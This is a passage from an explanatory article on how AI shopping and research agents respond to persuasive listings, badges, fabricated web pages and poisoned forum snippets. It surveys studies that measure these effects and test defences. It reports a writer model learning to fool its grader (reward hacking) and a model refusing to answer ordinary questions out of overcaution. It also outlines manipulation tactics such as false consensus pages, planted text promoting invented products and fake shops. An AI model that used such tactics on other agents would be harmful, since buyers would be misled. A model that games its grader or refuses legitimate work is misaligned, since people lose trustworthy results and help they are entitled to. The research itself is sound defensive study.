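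Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the problem using mathematics questions with known answers. They trained a writer, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the verdicts of a weaker grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The writer's answers became more accurate at first. As training continued, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the grader became worse at telling the writer's right answers from its wrong ones. Without being told to mislead the grader, the writer had learned to produce wrong solutions that the grader accepted. The researchers could see the decline in accuracy only because they had the correct answers.

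### When an opponent can answer back

In all of these experiments, one writer tries to impress the grader and nobody argues the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that persuasion can make a grader more accurate when an opponent is present.

The questions were about science fiction stories, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge, a person or a model, could not read the story. In a debate, two models that had read it argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

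| Help available | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. The model judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, while among consultants it gave more help to those arguing for the wrong answer.

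The debates differed from ordinary persuasive writing in three ways. An opponent could point out false statements, one side always argued for the correct answer, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues say that without such verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. A coffee machine's product page is closer to consultancy. Rival sellers compete for the same buyer, but they rarely use their own pages to check its claims, and none of them has to recommend the machine that suits the buyer best.

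When no one argues the other side, readers have to rely largely on what they already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models persuaded unsure people of true and false claims equally well, but that false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth.

Later work on debate has had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate's benefits were less clear when the judge had the same information as the debaters. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that a critic made the judge more accurate but optimizing the critic added little.

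Kenton and colleagues trained the writer to act as a critic too. The critic argued that each solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the grader rejected the solution. The writer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued instead of declining.

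This critic had to attack correct solutions as well as flawed ones. In early trials, it learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the grader favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep the contest balanced, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

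## What shopping agents respond to and what sellers can gain

A shopping agent usually has no critic to help it choose between listings. Besides the sellers' wording, the page shows prices, ratings and badges, and the shop decides the order of the listings. The value of good wording therefore depends on how much these other things affect the agent's choice.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured both what shopping agents respond to and what sellers can gain. They built ACES, a mock online shop in which they controlled every part of the page, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. They then had another model rewrite a seller's listing and counted the extra sales.

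### A shop with shuffled shelves

The shop sold eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent took a screenshot of the page and bought one item. Its instructions were to choose a good product for a typical person, with no other requirements. The shop had no detail pages, so everything that could affect the choice was on the screen.

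The researchers began with tests that had one right answer, in which the eight listings were identical except for one price or rating. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the product with a 1% discount in 9.3% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the one rated 0.1 points higher in 28.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely failed either test. In some failures the model treated all the products as the same. In others its output called the lower price a display error or stated a preference for the "standard" price. A seller with a slightly better offer therefore can't rely on an agent to choose it.

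For the main experiment, the researchers made 500 versions of each page. They shuffled the listings, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave randomly chosen listings a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining" tag. In a real shop, an "Overall Pick" tag tends to go to products that already sell well. Because the researchers assigned it at random, any extra sales came from the tag itself.

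### From a coefficient to a probability

Allouah and colleagues summarized each model's purchases with a *conditional logit*, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives every listing a score, called its utility:

U = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

P(agent buys listing j) = e^(U of listing j) ÷ sum of e^U over all eight listings

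The purchases determine the coefficients, such as a, b and the value of each badge. A badge adds its coefficient to one listing's utility and leaves the other seven listings' utilities unchanged. This multiplies the listing's purchase odds by e raised to the power of that coefficient.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a coefficient of 1.060. A listing that Claude buys 10% of the time has odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. The badge multiplies these odds by e^1.060 = 2.89, giving 0.321, which is a probability of 0.321 ÷ 1.321 = 24.3%. The table applies the same steps to other changes, each starting from 10%. The price row uses the published coefficients.

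| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The shop awards the badge and customers supply the ratings, so a seller has little direct control over the two strongest influences in the table. Sellers often control claims of scarcity, but these had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

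Sellers can still benefit from advertising despite the penalty for a "Sponsored" tag, because they mainly buy advertisements to get a better position. With Claude as the buyer, a seller would have to cut the price by 8% to make up for the tag, but moving from the bottom row to the top would let the same seller more than double the price without losing sales. With Gemini, making up for the tag would take an 11% price cut, and the better row would allow only a 17% increase, so the seller would gain much less from advertising.

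### Position, and an instruction to ignore it

An agent with no preference for any position would buy each of eight identical listings 12.5% of the time, but the coefficients imply very different rates.

| Buyer | Best position | Chance of purchase | Worst position | Chance of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
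| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. The top left corner was by far the best position for GPT-4.1, while Claude would buy an identical product there only 11% of the time. A shop therefore can't sell a single "top" position that works on every agent.

The researchers then told the agents to ignore position and judge only the products' details, but most of the position effect remained. Being in the top row multiplied a listing's odds of being chosen by 3.5 for Claude, 2.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for Gemini without the instruction, and by 2.8, 2.7 and 1.5 with it. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude, although their standard errors suggest a small real reduction.

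A prompt that also described the user as price-sensitive had much more influence. With it, the "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all its effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and most of it on Gemini. Products in the top row still had an advantage with Claude and GPT-4.1, though a smaller one.

These biases persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of products, as a shop might supply directly to an agent. For Claude, the first product in the list had 7.5 times the odds of being bought that the last one had. The "Overall Pick" badge had an even stronger effect than before, raising a 10% chance of purchase to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

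The effects can also change without warning. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the release clearly favoured the top one. Although the listings stayed the same, the best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. A seller who had adapted a listing to the preview would have had to redo it.

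Later models seem to share the general pattern. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues on a newer round of ACES experiments, lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as buyers. It again reports position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large benefit from the platform's endorsement, but gives no effect sizes.

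The original study left out models that reason at length before they answer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. A product's position affected the final choice mainly at low effort, so the ACES figures may overstate how much position sways agents that reason at length. The agents were also less likely to inspect products in the middle of a list, a pattern that human shoppers did not show.

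### What one rewrite gained

To test what sellers can gain, Allouah and colleagues first recorded 200 purchases in each category and picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, a list of the product's features and the market shares of all eight products, and asked it to improve the product's title using only the listed features. The agents then shopped another 200 times with the listings in the same shuffled orders, so only the new wording could explain a consistent change in sales.

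| Buyer | Average gain in market share | Products with large, statistically significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | Toilet paper (15.4), iPhone cover (9.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | Mouse pad (21.8), office lamp (16.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | iPhone cover (23.6), toothpaste (9.0) |

The researchers found no significant change in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buyer. If the reported averages give the eight products equal weight, the six cases in the table account for about 90% of the total gain, and the other 18 gained only about half a point on average. Some of those 18 may have had modest real gains or losses that the test could not detect. For example, a product that sells in 20% of 200 trials has to gain about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

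The successful edit to the mouse pad's title was small. The original title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector, Mouse Pad, Office Desk Mat" and listed several more names for the same object. The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". It was shorter, named the material more exactly and moved the practical features forward. GPT-4.1 had suggested adding "Large" only if it was true, then used the word in all three of its proposed titles. The pad measures 23.6 by 13.7 inches, so the word is fair for a mouse pad.

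This title gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. The text may have suited GPT-4.1 in particular, because that model also wrote it and was given sales figures from trials in which GPT-4.1 was the buyer. But the largest gain in the experiment, 23.6 points, came with Gemini as the buyer.

A single rewrite is thus an unreliable way to influence an agent, even when the writer knows the competition and what the agent has been buying. It usually produces no detectable change. Sellers still have good reason to try, because a rewrite costs almost nothing and occasionally earns more than it cost. A seller with query access to the buyer model can also keep testing titles until one works. Allouah and colleagues made only one attempt per product, so their results don't show how often a second or third title would have succeeded after the first failed. Some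 products may have been too weak for any honest title to help. Only one seller in each shop used a writer model, and the gains might shrink if the others did the same.

### How much extra an agent will pay for a sentence

Market share is an awkward measure of persuasion because it can't exceed 100%. If an agent always buys a coffee machine when its page says "best seller" or "recommended by experts", the two phrases look equally strong, even if one is more persuasive. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by making the agent pay more for the product it prefers.

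They start with two products that have the same price, rating and specifications, and add a sentence to one of them. They ask a model which product it would recommend, then raise the price of the one with the added sentence in steps, up to 26%. The *price-equivalent* of the sentence is the premium at which the model is as likely to choose one product as the other:

price-equivalent = the smallest premium g at which P(model chooses the product with the sentence) ≤ ½

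Suppose a model chooses the "best seller" coffee machine 55% of the time at a 12% premium and 22% of the time at an 18% premium. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at a premium of about 12.9%. On a $100 machine, the "best seller" claim would be worth about $12.90 to the seller.

At every premium, each product has the sentence equally often and appears first equally often, so a preference for one product or position can't be mistaken for an effect of the sentence. The full audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model on which the researchers tested every sentence.

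| Added text | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 1% | 1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1% | 2% |
| Best-selling, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 13% | 15% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21% | 21% |
| Recommended by experts in the field | 20% | 22% |
| Only a few left in stock | 2% | 2% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival's page says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 22% | over 26% |
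| A neutral factual sentence | 2% | 2% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the neutral sentence nearly 100% of the time, about as often as those described as having 10,000 customers. The price test shows that the neutral sentence only broke a tie. Choice rates can even rank two cues in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones described as nearly out of stock 95% of the time and those described as kept by nine in ten buyers only 72% of the time, but it stopped choosing the scarce ones once they cost about 2% more.

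A premium is sometimes reasonable, since high sales can be a sign of quality and a careful person might also pay more for something that experts recommend. The premium for the line about returns is harder to defend, because both pages state the same return rate and GPT-4o responded only to the framing. Another reframing, writing a percentage as a fraction, had no effect. A recommendation from "audio experts" added only 1.9% for a coffee machine, so GPT-4o did, in effect, take the relevance of an endorsement into account.

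Other models had different weaknesses. The experts' recommendation of headphones had an effect of 14.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, 8.4% on GPT-4o mini and 1.6% on Claude Sonnet. The way the other page described its returns had no effect on Llama but a 7.6% effect on Claude.

These figures don't rank the models by gullibility, because they combine two things. In a simple model of choice,

price-equivalent = pull of the sentence ÷ sensitivity to price

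Claude Sonnet's figure for experts is low partly because it reacts so strongly to price. When prices were equal, it chose the recommended headphones at least three quarters of the time. Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, hardly responded to price. It kept choosing the best seller at more than twice the price, and it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%.

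The same kind of calculation on the ACES coefficients gives much larger values. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge would offset a 92% higher price. A shop's own endorsement may influence agents more than a seller's claim, but the set-ups also differ. The ACES shop sold eight different products, so a higher price could go with a better one. In the audit, the two products were equivalent except for price and one sentence, so even a small premium stood out.

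To measure the effect of wording alone, Buecheler and colleagues also had a model rewrite one product description twelve times without changing the facts, which included the best-seller and scarcity claims. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, or about $2 to $8 on a $100 product. This spread is almost entirely due to phrasing, but it comes from one pair of products and one buyer. The choice of claim mattered more. When the researchers picked the strongest of nine sentences in one round of tests and measured it again in another, its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine.

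The order of the sentences from weak to strong is more reliable than the exact percentages. There were only six pairs of products in each category, and the value of the sentence about 10,000 customers ranged from 10% to over 26% across the headphone pairs. Rewording the request to the agent changed the values of the stronger sentences by up to 8 percentage points. For Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, supplying the same product information as structured data raised the value of the sentence about 10,000 customers from 2.0% to 10.8%.

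### Sentences as tie-breakers

Competing products usually differ in more than their persuasive text. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how the effect of that text changes as the other differences disappear. Their system, ABxLab, sits between a website and an agent and edits each page before the agent reads it. The agent opened two product pages in a test shop and put one product in the cart. On one page, the researchers added a line below the title, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

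The study included more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. For five of the models, the table shows how many percentage points a product gained from the added line, averaged over ten different lines.

| Buyer | Products as listed | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
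| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

When ratings differed, GPT-5 and o3 mostly followed them. When neither ratings nor prices settled the choice, a single line of persuasive text often did. Such text is therefore most valuable to sellers of near-identical goods, who have little else to compete on. The averages somewhat overstate the effect of rhetoric, because one of the ten lines was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which makes the offer better. But the claim about Wirecutter had the largest effect.

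Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure, but their figures support this less clearly for persuasive text than for ratings. When 30 people made the same choices as the models between products with their listed ratings and prices, adding persuasive text gained a product 9.9 points. The effect was smaller for nine of the 17 models. The study did not test people on products with equal ratings and prices, where most of the models were most easily swayed.

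As in the ACES shop, information about the user could override the seller's text. When the prompt included a short remark that the user didn't trust experts, the added lines lost almost all their effect. When the remark was instead that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents followed the lines almost every time and paid little attention to price or rating.

The two studies differ on which position helps. Buecheler and colleagues found a preference for the first option, while most models in ABxLab favoured the second page they viewed when ratings were equal. One possible reason is that the agents in ABxLab had to open the pages one after the other, so the second was the last one they read before choosing.

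### Details the agent never looks up

In all these experiments, the agent could see the relevant facts or reach them with one click. Real shopping may require more effort, and an agent can miss the better offer because it doesn't look for it. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports on Tool-Lab, another experiment by Wadi and Ma. Eight models had to choose between packages of coffee and request each piece of information separately, including the price and weight needed to work out which coffee was cheapest per ounce.

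| Instruction to the agent | Lowest unit price chosen when requests were free | When each request cost a simulated $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |
| A vaguer goal | 89% | 29% |

When the goal was vague and requests cost money, the models often didn't ask for the weight, and sometimes didn't even ask for the cents in the price. Separate fields for dollars and cents are unusual, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and some models still skipped the weight. The $10 charge is artificial too, but it stands in for real limits on how long an agent searches and how many pages it opens. Under such limits, sellers with a good unit price may gain from putting it in the title, where the agent sees it without asking, and those with a poor one may gain from leaving it in the details.

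## Whether written influence can sell a worse product or a false claim

Most of the shopping experiments so far measured how wording affects a choice between similar products. If two coffee machines are equally good, a buyer whose agent follows a "best seller" label loses at most the extra price the agent will pay for the labeled machine. It is harder to make a model recommend a machine that lacks a feature the buyer asked for, or one that doesn't exist, because the model then has to act against the buyer's interest, sometimes with evidence of the problem in its context.

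Three controlled studies tested this. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) promoted products that suited the user less well than others on the list. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built SearchGEO, a test that inserts fabricated web pages into an agent's search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added short texts promoting invented businesses and products to publicly editable pages. The success rates are not directly comparable because each study defined success differently.

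| Study | What the text promoted | What the attacker controlled | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A product that fit the request worse than its rivals | One short source among those given to the model | The product is in the top three |
| Chen and colleagues | A named brand or service, with fabricated pages as support | The first result, or the first three, out of ten | The answer recommends it |
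| Zhang and colleagues | An invented business or product | About 13 words on an existing page | The report mentions it by name |

The models also had different ways to check claims. In SafeGEO, every source except the promoted one stayed truthful, and some could contradict it. Agents in SearchGEO saw real results beside the fabricated ones and could search again. Zhang and colleagues' agents would find nothing about an invented restaurant beyond the added sentence.

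### Products that fail the user's requirements

Wen and colleagues wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six kinds of product, including office chairs, baby monitors and software that transcribes meetings. They used ChatGPT's shopping research tool to collect candidate products and web sources for each request. GPT-5.5 then divided each request into requirements and preferences and assessed every product against both. People audited 60 of the cases.

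The reference ranking puts products that meet every requirement ahead of those that don't. Within each group, it orders products by a score:

score = α × share of requirements met + (1 − α) × fit with preferences − penalties

The constant α sets the weight of requirements relative to preferences. The penalties cover missing or conflicting evidence, safety or privacy concerns, and severe mismatches. The reader models did not receive these scores.

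For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not right answers and promoted them one at a time. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-line page for the seller, and the other sources stayed the same. A truthful version stated the product's main drawback. The attack versions used seven tactics, alone or in combination: hiding the drawback, claiming a feature the product lacked, piling up praise that had little to do with the request, posing as an independent buyer's guide, citing vague benchmarks, making the product more prominent, and giving the model instructions. This produced 22 variants, eight of which imitated pages a seller might publish. The table gives averages for those eight.

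| Reader model | Promoted product in top three: truthful page | Attack page | First choice fails a requirement: truthful page | Attack page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The largest increase was 83.2 percentage points, when Devstral read a page that combined all seven devices. The truthful and attack pages had the same format and almost the same length, so the difference came from their content. Ten lines of sales copy were enough to change the outcome, even though the sources for each request totaled about 3,900 words.

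The better products mostly stayed in the top three recommendations. With Gemma, at least one of the right answers appeared there in 67.9% of attacked cases, compared with 71.2% with the truthful page. The flawed product seems to have been listed alongside the better one, often above it. A person who reads all three could still find the better product, but an agent that buys the first one would not.

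With all three of the smaller models, leaving out a product's drawback worked better than claiming that the product met a requirement it failed. The two variants used the same vague evidence and the same emphasis, and with Gemma, for example, the omission scored 84.0% and the false claim 75.4%. The page with the false claim probably still mentioned the drawback, since each variant changed only the lines needed for its own persuasive devices. Another variant only stressed the product's popularity and made it more prominent, yet it put the product in the top three in 73% to 89% of cases. A check for false statements would therefore miss much of the harm.

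Wen and colleagues also found that when misleading lines changed the evidence behind an answer, Gemma overlooked the product's drawback 54.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% otherwise. Products whose drawback Gemma overlooked reached the top three in 92.8% of cases. Even when Gemma recognized the drawback, the product reached the top three 58.6% of the time.

The researchers tried five simple defences on the three smaller models. A prompt that required clear support for important claims lowered the share of promoted products in the top three by 2.8 to 15.1 points. Telling the model to ignore instructions in its sources changed little, because most of the pages contained none. Asking for a reason and a citation with each recommendation raised the share for two of the models. The most effective defence was to have the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking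 the products. This cut the share to 49.9% for Gemma, 39.1% for Qwen and 73.2% for Devstral, still far above the levels with a truthful page.

These rates are high, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. SafeGEO is a fixed-context test, meaning the model was always given the seller's page. Three of the four models tested were small open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest of 2026.

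### Recommendations that rest on fabricated pages

SearchGEO covers more capable models and uses a stricter criterion for a successful attack. Chen and colleagues study *corrupted endorsement*, in which an agent turns manipulated web content into a claim, recommendation or action that the user is expected to trust. An attack succeeds only if the final answer recommends the attacker's target, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini, and not if the agent merely retrieves or cites a fabricated page.

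The test has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. The table shows each attack's average success rate across the models and its success rate on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model.

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
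|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text presented as fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A claim in the search snippet but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |
| All attacks | 13.4% | 31.4% |

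As in the recent tests of planted instructions, commands did much worse than claims. The hidden instructions and hidden facts were in the same invisible parts of the page, so the difference on Gemini 3 Flash (2.3% for instructions, 18.2% for facts) came from the type of text alone.

Agreement between sources mattered more than repetition. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one fabricated page to 55% with two and 77% with three when the pages looked like different kinds of source. Repeating one institution's page had no such effect. Moving the fabricated pages down the results made no significant difference, whereas position had strong effects in the shopping experiments. A writer model can produce this kind of false consensus, such as a news story, a professional body's advice and a forum post, as easily as one advertisement. Getting all three pages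 into the search results is harder, and in the experiment they were already there.

The models varied widely in how often they endorsed the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and GPT-5.4-mini did in only two cases (0.8%). Larger models often resisted better than smaller ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the target in 12.5% of cases, compared with none for Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash did in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for V4 Pro. Size did not reliably predict resistance across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed the target in 21.2% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the small GPT-5.4-nano.

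Zero successes in 264 cases does not rule out a true success rate of about 1%, even if the cases were independent. An attack can also influence an answer without winning a recommendation. Chen and colleagues rated, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal. Among answers where the chain of citations failed to win an endorsement, 15.0% still scored at least 0.3.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fabricated pages, served as the judge, and was one of the models tested. That could have favoured it, but the pattern of results held when Claude rewrote the pages, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the judge on every sampled case.

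### A sentence on a page that anyone can edit

SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's pages rank at the top of the results. Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to reach the model without assuming this. They studied *deep-research agents*, which break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. They asked five such systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription.

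In the three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 17% to 23% of the retrieved pages came from platforms where users write the content. Reddit supplied more than half of these, and most of the rest came from YouTube and Facebook. The same pages appeared repeatedly for differently worded questions, including one product-comparison video that appeared for 11 questions on its topic. An attacker can therefore find a page that agents already use and add a comment to it, without knowing what people will ask. In the two commercial systems, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research.

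The researchers attacked only the open systems, running them on GPT-4o-mini. They altered the search results before they reached the agent, so nothing false appeared on the live web. For each topic and system, they picked the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words to its search snippet. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report called it "highly recommended".

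| System | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the target | Report named the target, given that the page reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text. In the results, that range covers only the runs in which the page reached the agent (the last column of this table).

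The added text could also be a very small part of what the agent read. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, an added passage of about 130 words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the retrieved content. When the passage reached the agents, 30% to 53% of their reports still named the target.

A mention among several real restaurants is a mild failure, but the researchers' test on dietary supplements and similar substances is more worrying. They adapted 460 questions from online communities, such as whether to take a certain compound, and promoted a compound that does not exist. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, named the compound. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum reported that people were already posting such content, and the moderators changed their practices.

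### Fake deals and fake shops

When an agent buys a product instead of recommending it, the user may have no chance to object. In a trial reported in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought a plainly fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought one about 42% of the time on average. A deal attracts buyers through its price as well as its wording, so the figure does not measure persuasion alone. But it suggests that most agents can miss a flaw that is obvious to a person.

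Sumsub (2025) describes an earlier Microsoft experiment in which 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents traded in a simulated market with simulated money. Dishonest sellers used fake reviews, appeals to authority and planted instructions. GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-20b sent all their payments to dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

Real shoppers face a similar problem. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers use AI to copy real online shops and that shopping agents often can't tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that Spokeo, a data aggregator, found 65 shops imitating 60 brands. It also reports that when Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked chatbots where to buy certain brands, more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake,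 infringing or invalid website. That category includes more than fraud, and Podqi sells protection against such sites. But in one case, Perplexity sent people looking for Stussy clothing to an imitation of the brand's site and called it the best place to start for "guaranteed authentic items".

ChatGPT's shopping results included copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, according to a report in *The Guardian* relayed by Android Authority. People who ordered from the fake shops lost their money and exposed their payment details. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and become part of another retailer, Next, but shoppers still searched for its old website. According to Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*, some of the fake sites disappeared from ChatGPT's results after OpenAI learned of them.

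These shops falsely claim to be run by the real brand and copy its logo, pictures and descriptions, so a model that judges only the text has little evidence that the claim is false. Most of the evidence is in the web address, the missing contact details and warnings on other sites.

### What makes a model harder to mislead

Claude models resisted best in SearchGEO, the fake-deal trial and Microsoft's market, but they are not immune to false claims. In the restaurant and tour experiments described earlier, a writer model that could lie and revise its text after each ranking sometimes got its chosen business to the top of Claude Sonnet 5's list. SearchGEO's pages were fixed in advance, so a model that rejected their false claims may still accept one that another model has repeatedly revised to persuade it.

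The two most resistant models in SearchGEO seem to have had different reasons for their resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the fabricated pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini ran only 1.4 searches per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely more on what they learned in training.

That would make a model easier to mislead on subjects it knows little about, and a further test fits this. The researchers asked the two models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a recent program for running AI agents. Three fabricated pages promoted a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In a wider test on three agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 fabricated skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

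Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it was so cautious that it gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions, even with clean search results. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using a skill for it. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the agent would only read information and not act on it, the model stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still usually gave no useful answer. A low rate of corrupted endorsements is therefore a good result only if the model still recommends things that are real.

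Agents also repeat some false claims less often than others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, once the altered page reached the agent, an invented alternative to the roadside assistance company AAA appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible, but each figure comes from few runs.

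Evidence against a claim helps only if the model uses it. SafeGEO's best defence halved the success rate with Qwen without adding new information, by making the model compare the sources before it ranked the products. Such a comparison can't reveal that Sol Azteca is fictitious, because no page says that the restaurant doesn't exist. The agent would have to search for it by name and treat the lack of an address, a menu or any other review as a reason to leave it out.

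## Whether the effect carries over to other models and the live web

A seller rarely knows which model a customer will ask. One shopper uses ChatGPT, another uses Gemini, and either model may change next month. Tuned text is therefore much more useful if it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on reader models it was not tuned on. Without transfer, the seller has to tune text separately for each model and again after each update, such as the one that changed which row of products Gemini preferred. Transfer would also make it much easier for an AI system to sway other systems, because it would not have to study each one in advance.

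In the experiments described so far, strings tuned on Llama 3.1 8B did not help on GPT-5.1, but messages tuned on GPT-4 Turbo also worked on Perplexity's Sonar. Neither test required an engine to find the page by itself.

### Six listings for one product

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested transfer with pages on a public website. Their benchmark, LIVE-GEO, has 80 fictional brands in obscure categories, such as an "anoxic sourdough crock", so that the engines would find little else about them. Each brand had six listings with the same specifications and almost the same price. A script wrote the original listing from a template, and five methods rewrote it:

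- adding statistics, as in the 2023 GEO experiment
- the "content improvement" method from C-SEO Bench
- E-GEO's approach of optimizing the rewriting instruction
- AgenticGEO, which evolves rewriting strategies with the help of a model that predicts what an engine will prefer
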